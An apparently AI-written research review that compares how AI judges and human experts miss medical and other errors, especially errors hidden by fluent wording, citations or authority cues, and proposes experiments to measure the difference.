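*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tests judges on errors of known type and location. It uses MedAgentBench, a simulated medical record system with data from 100 anonymised patients, in which AI agents look up test results and order drugs, tests and referrals. Ghafouri selected 193 records of correctly completed tasks, 137 by AI agents and 56 scripted, all of which had passed two automatic checks, and made 416 copies with one error in each. If an error changed a value mentioned in the agent's final answer, the answer was changed too, to keep the record consistent.

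Six open-weight judges examined the correct and faulty records separately. The table shows how often they flagged each kind of error, on average, when they could see the agent's actions, the responses from the record system and the agent's reasoning:

| Inserted error | Number of cases | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right number with the wrong unit | 60 | 99% |
| Action on the wrong patient | 60 | 98% |
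| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 95% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 95% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% |
| Order reported as placed but never placed | 60 | 80% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 78% |
| Value reported wrongly | 60 | 49% |

Detection rates alone would favour a judge that flags everything. Ghafouri's main measure, discrimination, is the share of faulty records that a judge flags minus the share of their correct counterparts that it flags. This is the CRR minus the IRR, with each correct record counted once for every faulty copy made from it. The last two columns apply the signal-detection formulas to the published rates:

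| Judge | Faulty records flagged | Correct records flagged | Discrimination | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 3% | 0.81 | 2.9 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 89% | 5% | 0.81 | 2.9 | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% | 0.77 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| MedGemma 27B | 78% | 3% | 0.73 | 2.7 | −0.6 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 1% | 0.69 | 2.9 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 13% | 0.67 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The best two judges scored 0.81, and combining all six raised the score only to about 0.85, because the judges tended to miss the same errors. The smaller gpt-oss model ranks second to last on discrimination, but its d' is as high as the best judges'. It tells faulty records from correct ones about as well as they do, but it is more lenient.

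MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 with additional medical training, did worse than the general model. It also missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine. Nine cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the result is a good reason not to choose a judge just because of its medical training.

These judges could check the actions against the patient's data. Given only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and could not tell faulty records from correct ones. Many of the errors left the final answer unchanged, so no judge could have detected them from that information. Adding the record system's responses to the actions raised average discrimination by 0.39.

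A judge with a discrimination score of 0.81 would still produce mostly false alarms if errors were rare. Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be real if 1% of records contained an error. Among 10,000 records, 100 would be faulty, and the judge would flag about 85 of them along with about 255 of the 9,900 correct ones. With errors in 5% of records, 63% of the warnings would be real. Hospital staff who found that three warnings in four were false might start to ignore them, or make the judge more lenient and let more errors through.

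The judges also sometimes noticed an error and passed it anyway. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for verdicts of "safe", and nine acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the patient's record. Better medical knowledge wouldn't fix this, since the judge already had the correct value. GPT-4o had likewise noticed the wrong paragraph of Article 107 and accepted it.

A simple rule-based checker caught some of the errors the judges missed. The checker detected 71% of the errors by itself, and a majority vote of the judges detected 87%. Together they detected 97%. The checker was weakest on wrong codes and wrong units, which the judges nearly always caught.

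The study used short tasks with a single error in each, and no clinician reviewed its ratings of potential harm. The newest proprietary models might do better than the six judges it tested. Most of the errors are in structured orders, where a wrong dose is a number in a labelled field and might be easier to spot than in a fluent paragraph of advice.

### Fluent answers with altered medical facts

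Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DongYuan*, tested a judge on fluent medical prose. They were building a benchmark for the diagnosis of digestive disorders that combines Chinese and Western medicine, and they wanted to know whether they could trust Qwen3-32B to grade the answers. They took answers that experts had validated and made two versions of them. One was a paraphrase that kept the medical content. The other was just as fluent but had important medical facts or relationships changed. Their measure is the relative fall in the average score:

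fall = (score for accurate versions − score for altered versions) ÷ score for accurate versions

The overall fall was 38.3%, just short of the 40% that Li and colleagues had set as the threshold for strong discrimination between right and wrong answers. They still concluded that the judge was sensitive and reliable.

A fall of 38.3% means that if the accurate answers averaged 90 out of 100, the altered ones would average about 56. The fall was largest, at 47.0%, on the criterion that penalises invented content. When the researchers subtly changed the contraindications (the conditions under which a patient should not have a treatment), the score for clinical safety and effectiveness fell by only 29.7%, which would reduce an average of 90 to about 63.

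The altered answers may have deserved some of these points, since much of their content was still correct. That argument is weaker for the safety score, because a wrong contraindication can make the whole treatment dangerous. The averages also don't show how many altered answers would pass. The average would fall by nearly the same amount whether a judge took a third off every score or gave zero to a third of the answers and full marks to the rest. Raising the pass mark could fix the problem only in the first case.

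Omissions are even harder to detect, because every remaining sentence can be true. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied clinical notes that AI systems draft from consultations. It tested eight judge designs on pairs of notes, one complete and accurate and the other flawed, and measured how often the judge gave the flawed note the lower score. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. The rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the flawed note contained added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing.

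A note that leaves out a drug allergy reads as smoothly as one that includes it. Different instructions and voting did not help the judges much. Detection of omissions recovered only when Fox and colleagues had the judge list the facts from the consultation and check the note for each one. The judges had always had the missing facts, so the failure seems to come from how they read.

### Changing the tone while keeping the error

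These medical experiments vary whether an answer is correct while keeping its style roughly constant, so they show how often a judge catches an error in a competent-sounding answer. To show that judges defer to fluent, confident writing, a study would have to keep the error and vary how the answer sounds.

No known medical or legal study changes only the tone of an answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, warns that AI judges may overvalue fluent but weak reasoning, but it does not measure the effect. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) uses a design like Ghafouri's. It inserts one medical error into a model's answer and scores both versions with the rubrics of three health benchmarks, including HealthBench. The tone is the same in both versions, so the comparison tests only whether the rubrics are sensitive to errors.

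The most closely related experiments change cues other than how well an answer reads. Khurana and colleagues added citations to true and false medical and legal claims, though their models were not grading answers. Cai and colleagues attached explanations to answers about medical images.

Ghafouri compared how well judges detected the same errors with and without the agent's written reasoning, keeping the actions and patient data the same. Seeing the reasoning did not improve the judges' discrimination overall, and it lowered their detection of wrongly reported values by 0.18. The judges seem to have deferred to the explanation, since the correct value was available both times. But the reasoning could both repeat the wrong value and make it sound plausible, so the comparison does not show that tone caused the drop.

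## How often human experts are fooled in the same way

Most of the evidence against AI judges treats experts' verdicts as the truth. When GPT-4o gave 90 points to a Polish judgment that the examining committee gave 30, the obvious conclusion was that GPT-4o had made the mistake. That conclusion depends on an argument that researchers seldom spell out:

1. Experts can find the error in a wrong answer.
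2. They find it in the time they normally spend on such an answer.
3. Cues such as citations, credentials and fluent wording do not change their verdicts.
4. An expert's verdict is therefore a safe standard for an AI judge.

An anaesthetist can recognise 5 mg of adrenaline as an overdose, but might miss it in the last of forty messages at the end of a shift, or doubt their own memory if the answer quoted what looked like a new guideline. There is fairly good evidence that experts can find errors, but much weaker evidence that they do so at working speed and regardless of cues such as a quoted guideline.

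### What experts notice

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) recruited ten scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of research experience as graders. Each wrote twelve questions about three of their own papers. A system built on Mixtral, an older open model, answered from the text of the papers, and the graders thought aloud as they read the answers.

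Without guidance, all ten scientists found answers that misinterpreted their work, and six found answers that were completely wrong. Only one noticed invented citation details, such as false authors, dates or page numbers, and only by happening to see a mistake in their own name. Eight noticed such details when they used a checklist that asked about them. The researchers counted scientists, not answers, so these figures are not error rates. They suggest that experts check the science but skip the references, which is a problem if the references make a wrong answer look well founded.

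Something similar happened in an American insurance case, Lacey v. State Farm (2025), in which lawyers used AI tools to prepare a brief. Michael Wilner, a retired court judge, was handling part of the case as a court-appointed special master. He wrote in his order that the authorities cited in the brief had persuaded, or at least intrigued, him. Despite his legal knowledge, he had to look up the decisions before he discovered that some did not exist. Cases like this come to light only when someone checks, so they cannot show how often invented authorities persuade a court judge who doesn't check.

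Mathematicians can find errors that are much harder to see. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reviews how mathematicians have decided that proofs are correct. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, the referee Nick Katz asked questions that exposed a gap, which took a year to repair. But as Fukui points out, this was the most important result in decades, and the best possible experts were reading it.

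### Ordinary working time

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, edit them as needed and "send" them. Four drafts contained planted errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. One misspelt a drug name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as if the child had a stomach bug.

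The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports how 20 physicians handled four AI drafts containing errors. At least 13 of them (65%) missed each error. On average, they missed the errors in two-thirds of the drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, so at least 20% must have edited each draft but left the error in.

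Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain most of these missed errors. A primary care physician should recognise the signs of ketoacidosis, but only five of the 20 flagged the draft that missed them. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. Two of the errors were also failures to mention an emergency, and AI judges of clinical notes had similar trouble with omissions.

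The experiment shows that a physician's approval, given at roughly working speed, is poor evidence that a message is safe. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said the drafts were trustworthy. Every draft was fluent, so the experiment does not show that fluency misled the physicians.

Mathematical refereeing is slower but has similar limits. Fukui cites the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson's view that most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. Editors of leading journals told another researcher that they judge a paper's importance first, and that the later check never guarantees the paper is correct. After years of work on a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, a panel of referees was reportedly only "99% certain" that the proof was correct and could not check all the computations.

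Readers may check even less when they trust the author. Fields Medalist Vladimir Voevodsky discovered years after publication that an important lemma in one of his papers was wrong and that another of his well-known papers made a false claim. According to Fukui, the errors survived because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. This resembles deference to authority, although nobody knows whether readers would have caught the errors if an unknown author had written the papers.

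### Wrong advice from a language model

In summer 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

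Three physicians who did not know which group a participant was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed set. These averages cover all six cases, but only three cases in the flawed set contained flawed advice. If the flawed advice affected only those three, the reasoning score in them fell by about 23 points before adjustment.

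NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, calls the danger a "fluency trap" and reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The trial does not isolate the effect of fluency, because both groups had fluent recommendations and no group worked without them. Part of the difference between the groups may come from the good advice that the first group got in three cases and the second did not. A physician who misdiagnosed a case after bad advice, but would also have misdiagnosed it alone, was not misled by the advice.

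An earlier pilot avoided that problem by recording each physician's diagnosis before and after the advice. Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, showed 50 British general practitioners ten skin lesions with verdicts from a fictitious AI system, two of which were wrong. On those two, correct diagnoses fell from 46% to 22% after the advice. The pilot predates language-model advisers, included only two wrong verdicts, and tested generalists who were often unsure before the advice.

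Explanations do not reliably protect physicians either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. An eye-tracking study in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) suggests one reason. Experts who received explanations looked more at them and less at the shift plan they were deciding on. But they didn't accept significantly more of the advice, so looking at the plan less may not have made their decisions worse.

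### Citations that seem to support wrong advice

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the effect of a cue. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the choice of an AI system called CORA and up to five passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

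The advice helped overall. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 wrong answers corrected and 23 right answers lost. But the benefit and the harm both depended on whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported the advice:

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
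| Adopted CORA's right answer after a wrong one | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |

Physicians who saw no supporting citation nearly always resisted wrong advice. Those who thought they saw one gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases and kept it in the other 8 (34.8%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for that 34.8% is wide, from 17.2% to 52.6%.

If each disagreement counts as a verdict on CORA's advice, the signal-detection formulas give the physicians a criterion of 0.91 and a discriminability of 1.0 without apparent support, and −0.56 and 0.3 with it. With apparent support, they accepted advice far more readily and were worse at telling good advice from bad. The comparison is approximate because the physicians' initial answers were right whenever the advice was wrong, and vice versa.

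Chanda and colleagues measured apparent support using the physicians' own ratings, made after CORA's answer was visible, rather than assigning it at random. A physician who already suspected that CORA was right may have read an ambiguous passage more generously, in which case the suspicion caused the rating rather than resulting from it. The wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been more plausible regardless of their support. With only 23 cases, a few errors in the exam keys would matter a great deal.

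The physicians also had reason to trust a supportive citation. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when the majority saw support and 65.8% when it did not. Like the hypothetical judge with no medical knowledge that accepts every specialist-sounding answer, the physicians relied on a signal that was usually right, but unlike that judge, they already had the right answer.

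### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, report apparently much stronger resistance to wrong advice. In 2023, they had 223 dermatologists, with an average of 15 years' experience, classify skin lesions as benign or malignant before and after AI advice, and controlled whether that advice was right. Dermatologists who had first answered correctly kept their answer in 487 of the 569 cases where the advice was wrong, or 85.6%. The equivalent figure for Chanda and colleagues, with and without apparent support combined, is 64.6%.

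However, the same dermatologists also usually ignored good advice. When they were initially wrong and the AI was right, they changed their answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10.0%). After wrong advice, they gave up a slightly higher share of their right answers, 14.4%. So the 85.6% they kept reflects a general reluctance to change an answer more than an ability to spot bad advice. Their accuracy rose by only one percentage point on average.

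The comparison between 14.4% and 10.0% has the same weakness as before, since the dermatologists' wrong answers may have come from lesions that looked convincingly like something else. On a broader measure, Küper and colleagues found that the dermatologists relied slightly more on correct than incorrect advice. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, which would help them when its advice was wrong but also lead them to reject some correct advice.

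The two experiments are compatible. A dermatologist who has just inspected a lesion has first-hand evidence to weigh against the AI's verdict. A guideline passage is new evidence that appears to come from outside the AI. This could explain why physicians deferred to the AI more often in the later study, although the participants, questions and AI systems also differed.

### Authority, delivery and length

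The best direct evidence that a cue can influence experts comes from mathematics. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (2009), Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos showed the same arguments to different readers, with or without an expert mathematician's name. In some situations, both students and research mathematicians found an argument more persuasive when it carried the name. They concluded that authority matters only when the reader is uncertain about the argument's status. The study measured persuasiveness, so it doesn't show how often an expert's name leads readers to accept a false proof.

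Mathematicians also respond to how a proof reads. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes a "smell" that gives experienced readers a first impression of a proof before they check its steps. This impression has been reasonably reliable because mathematicians with poor intuition also tend to make superficial mistakes, which warn the reader. If a language model can avoid the superficial mistakes without having the intuition, readers won't get that warning from its proofs.

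The most famous demonstration that style can impress professionals is much weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. In 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly reported that they had hired an actor to play "Dr Myron L. Fox" and lecture on game theory and medical education. The talk was lively but full of contradictions and invented words. The 55 people in the three audiences, who included psychiatrists, psychologists and educators, rated it favourably, and none detected the hoax.

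The listeners were professionals, but not in game theory, so they resembled an AI judge with no knowledge of the subject. The questionnaire asked about qualities such as interest and organisation, so a listener could rate the talk highly without believing it. The study also had no comparison lecture with the same content and a dull delivery. Later researchers varied delivery and content separately, and found that expressive delivery raised students' ratings of a lecture much more than it raised their test scores.

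Evidence on whether experts prefer longer answers is mixed. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (2026) describes a study in which licensed health professionals preferred a chatbot's answers to physicians' in 78.6% of evaluations of 195 questions from a public forum. The chatbot's answers were substantially longer. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of advice on drug treatment, physicians' answers did better although the chatbot's were longer (a median of 186 words against 77). The evaluators recognised almost every chatbot answer as AI-written, so their opinion of AI may have affected the ratings. In both studies, the answers differed in content as well as length.

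### Specialists and AI-written proofs

AI-written proofs give specialists a new way to be misled, though the evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI released eleven preprints, each claiming progress on a central problem. OSVerify, an AI system that referees proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in every one that OpenAI's internal review had missed. Outside experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision.

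It is unclear how much of the internal review was done by humans, so this doesn't prove that mathematicians were fooled. AI reviewers also missed errors. In one case from the same work, several leading models checked an early draft of a proof over twelve rounds and found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places. Nobody tested whether reviewers would have checked a less polished draft more carefully.

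Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, which covers ten results that OpenAI announced on August 1, 2026. They examined 18 assessments of individual chapters and found no surviving, confirmed error of substance in a principal result. One apparent error was a reviewer's mistake, caused by a PDF-to-text conversion that deleted a bar over a symbol and reversed the meaning. An expert who reads a damaged copy can reject a correct proof, and a study that used that verdict as its standard would count an AI judge's correct acceptance as an error.

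In parts of mathematics, experts are no longer the standard for correctness. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude. Independent checkers accepted it within a day, before anyone had written out the full argument for human readers. Experts still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend.

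An expert's first impression can be right even when the expert has not checked the work, as Fukui's own experience shows. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a proof about magic squares to a number theory journal. A reviewer declined to search it for errors, saying that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a hidden one, and suggested formalising it in Lean. Doing so exposed a step that Fukui had not proved. The problem's history was useful evidence, but it would have counted against a correct proof too. Medicine and law have no equivalent of Lean for checking whether such a suspicion is right.

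### Why the error rates can rarely be compared

It is tempting to put these figures beside those for AI judges and ask who does better. The table shows why that fails:

| Who was tested | Task | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, Chanda and colleagues | Reconsider an exam answer after seeing an AI's answer and sources | Giving up a right answer when the AI is wrong | 35% |
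| Dermatologists, Küper and colleagues | Reconsider the classification of a lesion after AI advice | Giving up a right answer when the AI is wrong | 14% |
| Primary care physicians, PcMED Project | Edit and send AI-drafted messages | Leaving a planted error in | 67% |
| Six proprietary AI judges, Cai and colleagues | Grade an answer about a medical image | Accepting a wrong answer | about 67% |
| Six open AI judges, Ghafouri | Check a record of clinical actions | Missing a tenfold dose error | 7% |

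The two 67% rates measure different things. The physicians had to notice a problem in one of several messages without being told to look for it. The AI judges had to grade a single answer, but often could not tell what the image showed. The 7% rate comes from judges given the patient's data and told to look for unsafe actions.

The denominators differ as well. The rates for dermatology include only cases in which the physician had already answered correctly, so they exclude errors made because the physician didn't know the answer. The figure for the proprietary AI judges includes every wrong answer, whether or not the judge knew the right one. Excluding questions that a judge could not answer would probably lower that figure. None of the physicians' rates in the table comes from an experiment that assigned a cue at random, so none measures deference as strictly as Cai and colleagues did when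 they added explanations to fixed answers.

Experiments on models use cues that nobody has tried on physicians in the same form. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) gave models a physician's wrong answer with different claims about the physician's seniority. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted most towards the wrong answer when it was attributed to a specialist in the field. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) compares how often models abandon a correct diagnosis when a clinician suggests a wrong one, with and without a rationale. Researchers could show the same arguments to physicians to compare physicians directly with models.

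Guiming Chen and colleagues compared people and models on invented references in 2024, but the people were not specialists judging answers in their own field. The closest comparison with physicians is *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which ten physicians and five language models decided whether patients could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o had rewritten some of the patients' descriptions in a more colourful or more uncertain tone, and had changed or removed the patient's gender in others.

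On the original descriptions, GPT-4o was right in 91.7% of decisions and the physicians in 90.5%. Rewriting them in a colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. Gourabathina and colleagues then kept only the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after rewriting, to exclude rewrites that had altered the medical facts. On these cases, averaged over all the rewrites, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while the models' fell by 1.3 to 14.2.

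This is useful evidence that models are less stable than physicians, but it exaggerates the difference. Only cases in which the physicians held steady were kept, so they were bound to look steady. The correct answers were also the physicians' own majority recommendations on the original descriptions. Finally, the tone was the patient's rather than that of an answer under review, and a patient's anxious wording may give a physician useful information.

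### The experiment that would settle it

A fair test would give experts and AI judges the same answers, the same cues and the same task. Researchers could start with a few hundred clinical questions and write one right and one wrong answer to each. Before they added any cues, a separate panel with unlimited time and access to references would confirm which answer was right, so that the cues couldn't influence the panel's decision.

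Each answer would then have a plain version and versions that each add one cue. For citations, Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong recommendations with sources that support them, contradict them, or only match the topic, and with no sources. A wrong dose would rarely have a source that supports it, so the most informative version is probably the one that cites a real guideline on adrenaline that doesn't mention the dose.

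Each expert would see only one version of each question, chosen at random, and would accept or reject the answer without knowing who wrote it. AI judges would grade each version in a fresh session with the same instructions and the same access to reference works. Half of the experts might have two minutes per answer and the rest as long as they liked, to show how many more errors experts can find when they aren't working at their usual speed. Experts would see some answers again after a few weeks, to measure how often they change their verdict on an unchanged answer.

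The comparison would then use the same measures for both groups, mainly how far the correct rejection rate falls when the cue appears, to test whether it falls further for the AI judge. This involves four rates, one with and one without the cue for each group. If each rate is near 50% and based on n verdicts, its variance is about 0.25/n, and the difference between the two falls has a standard error of about 1/√n. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points requires a standard error of about 0.10/2.8, so each rate needs about 780 verdicts.

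The experts would therefore need to give about 1,560 verdicts on wrong answers and as many on right ones, since the incorrect rejection rate matters too. That is roughly 3,100 verdicts for one cue and one time limit, more than four times the 736 decisions that Chanda and colleagues collected. About 200 experts could provide them by grading 16 answers each. Verdicts by the same expert tend to be similar, so the experiment would need more verdicts than this. The cost of hiring so many experts may explain why nobody seems to have run it.

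Average error rates would not show whether experts and AI judges accept the same wrong answers, which matters to anyone who wants an expert to check an AI judge. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose an audit that sorts cases into four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, and both wrong. They know of no hospital that has published such a table. In their worked example, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075, or 0.71%, of cases. In the example, both are wrong in 1.5% of cases, about twice as many, so the second check catches fewer errors than it would if the errors were independent.

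Their audit concerns diagnosis, but it would work for grading too. Suppose that, of 100 plainly worded wrong answers, an expert accepts 20, an AI judge accepts 40, and 10 are accepted by both. With a citation added, the expert might accept 30 and the judge 55, with 25 accepted by both. The expert alone would seem only moderately affected, but the number of wrong answers accepted by both would rise from 10 to 25.

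The two sets of verdicts would also have to be independent. In a post hoc analysis of 58 cases from a trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, but in 3% when it answered before. An expert who reads the AI judge's verdict before grading could be influenced in the same way.

If a cue lowered the experts' criterion for accepting an answer as much as the AI judge's, some of the agreement that developers now take as a sign of a good AI judge would come from both deferring to the cue. If it barely affected the experts, their verdicts would remain a sound standard wherever they had time to find the error. On present evidence, the safest human standard is a verdict from experts who know that the answer may be wrong, and who have time to look up its sources and do so. Some of the expert panels in the studies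 of AI judges worked roughly like that, but a physician clearing an inbox does not.

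## Why AI judges accept polished errors, and what reduces it

An AI judge might reject an incorrect 5 mg dose when it is stated in plain words but accept the same dose in specialist language. The judge may have learned to prefer specialist language, either from people's ratings or because such text resembles its own. Or it may be unable to check the dose and so have only the presentation to judge by.

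They call for different remedies. If the cause is learned taste, a developer should retrain the judge or strip the polish from the answers. If it is fallback, the judge needs the correct answer, or the developer needs a judge that knows more. Each remedy is therefore also a test of the explanation behind it:

| Test | Learned taste predicts | Fallback predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Give the judge the correct answer | The cue still moves verdicts | The cue stops mattering |
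| Compare questions the judge can and cannot answer | The cue pushes about equally hard on both | The cue pushes only where the judge cannot answer |
| Retrain the judge to disregard the cue | The judge catches errors it used to pass | The judge drops the cue but still cannot find the errors |

Lukassen and colleagues found that cues tend to change more verdicts when a judge is unsure. Both fallback and a fixed preference for polish would produce this pattern. If polish always adds the same small amount to an answer's appeal, it will change close decisions and leave clear ones alone. The explanations differ on whether that amount grows when the judge is unsure, and counting changed verdicts doesn't measure the amount.

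In the data from Cai and colleagues, persuasive explanations lowered the correct rejection rate about half as much on easy questions, which the judges could nearly always answer, as on the main ones. Part of that difference is arithmetic, because the same effect changes a rate less when the rate is near 84% than when it is near 42%. On the z scale, which corrects for this, the fall is about 0.34 on the main questions and 0.24 on the easy ones, so knowledge removed only about a quarter of the effect. The exact fraction means little, because these are averages over 14 judges and the two sets contain different kinds of wrong answer. Still, if fallback were the only cause, the explanations would have almost no effect when the judge knows the answer.

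### Familiar text

One possible source of taste is familiarity. Language models work by predicting the next token, and perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a given text:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ]

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

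A judge that favoured low perplexity would be poor at catching a wrong dose, because clumsy wording can raise perplexity more than one wrong number does. Suppose a sentence has 30 tokens, and the model gives the correct dose, "0.5", a probability of 50% and the wrong dose, "5", a probability of 1%. Writing "5" raises the sentence's perplexity by only about 14% if the other 29 tokens stay as predictable as before. Clumsy wording that makes every token a third less likely raises it by 50%.

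*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) tested whether judges have this preference, using 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, each with two models' replies and a person's vote. For six open models, the study grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, and compared how often the model and the voters chose each reply. Most of the models favoured the more predictable reply, and four did so more strongly than people. For most of the models, it made little difference whether the judge had written one of the replies. Judges from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families showed the same pattern.

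GPT-4 had the strongest preference for its own replies. It agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its replies but only 42.5% of the votes against them. Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they could not check whether familiarity explains this preference.

Even where Wataoka and colleagues had the perplexities, the result doesn't clearly favour learned taste. They suggest that unpredictable text may come from fields the judge doesn't fully understand. If so, a judge that marked such text down would be reacting to its own lack of knowledge, which is closer to fallback than to learned taste.

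Later evidence suggests that familiarity plays a smaller part. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between a right and a wrong answer to translated exam questions, sometimes with the two answers in different languages. For English and Chinese answers, they also calculated perplexities for M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained to judge text in many languages. The correlation between its preference and the difference in perplexity between the two answers was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge favoured an English answer more strongly when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English. Something other than perplexity was therefore affecting its choices, though a preference for English is different from a preference for polish.

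*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports another result that familiarity doesn't predict. Judges evaluated selections, including some of their own, with each model's writing style removed. Each judge had a distinct pattern of selection, so its own selections should have looked the most familiar to it. But judges showed no significant preference for their own selections after the analysis controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges. This is weak evidence about polish, because the design removed the stylistic features that make up polish.

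None of this work measured perplexity for plain and polished versions of the same wrong answer. Familiarity may help explain why AI judges accept polished errors, but nobody has shown how much it contributes.

### Preferences in the training data

There is stronger evidence that AI judges learn a preference for polish from human ratings, because researchers have traced that preference to the data and then changed it. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the training data for their four reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

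The second figure is barely above half, yet the trained models were far more tolerant of jargon than the crowd workers who later judged the rewritten pairs. Across all five features in the study, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. A slight preference in the training data may therefore become a stronger one in the model. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not retrain models from scratch on data with different strengths of this preference, so the correlation by itself doesn't prove that the data caused the models' preference.

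They came closer to a causal test by retraining the models on counterfactual data. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. They then trained the models to prefer the original chosen answer to the embellished rejected one, mixing in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

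Retraining brought the models' choices closer to people's on three features. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The average over all five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

The retraining was meant to change how the models treat these features, and it supplied no correct answers to the questions they had been getting wrong. The improvement on jargon therefore supports the explanation that the models had learned a preference for it. But the method is flawed for grading specialist answers, because it always adds the feature to the answer that people had rejected, so the models learn to penalize the feature instead of ignoring it. For example, the original models chose structured answers about as often as people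 did, and retraining moved them away from that rate. A reward model that had learned to penalize jargon might similarly reject a physician's correct dose because the answer used medical terms.

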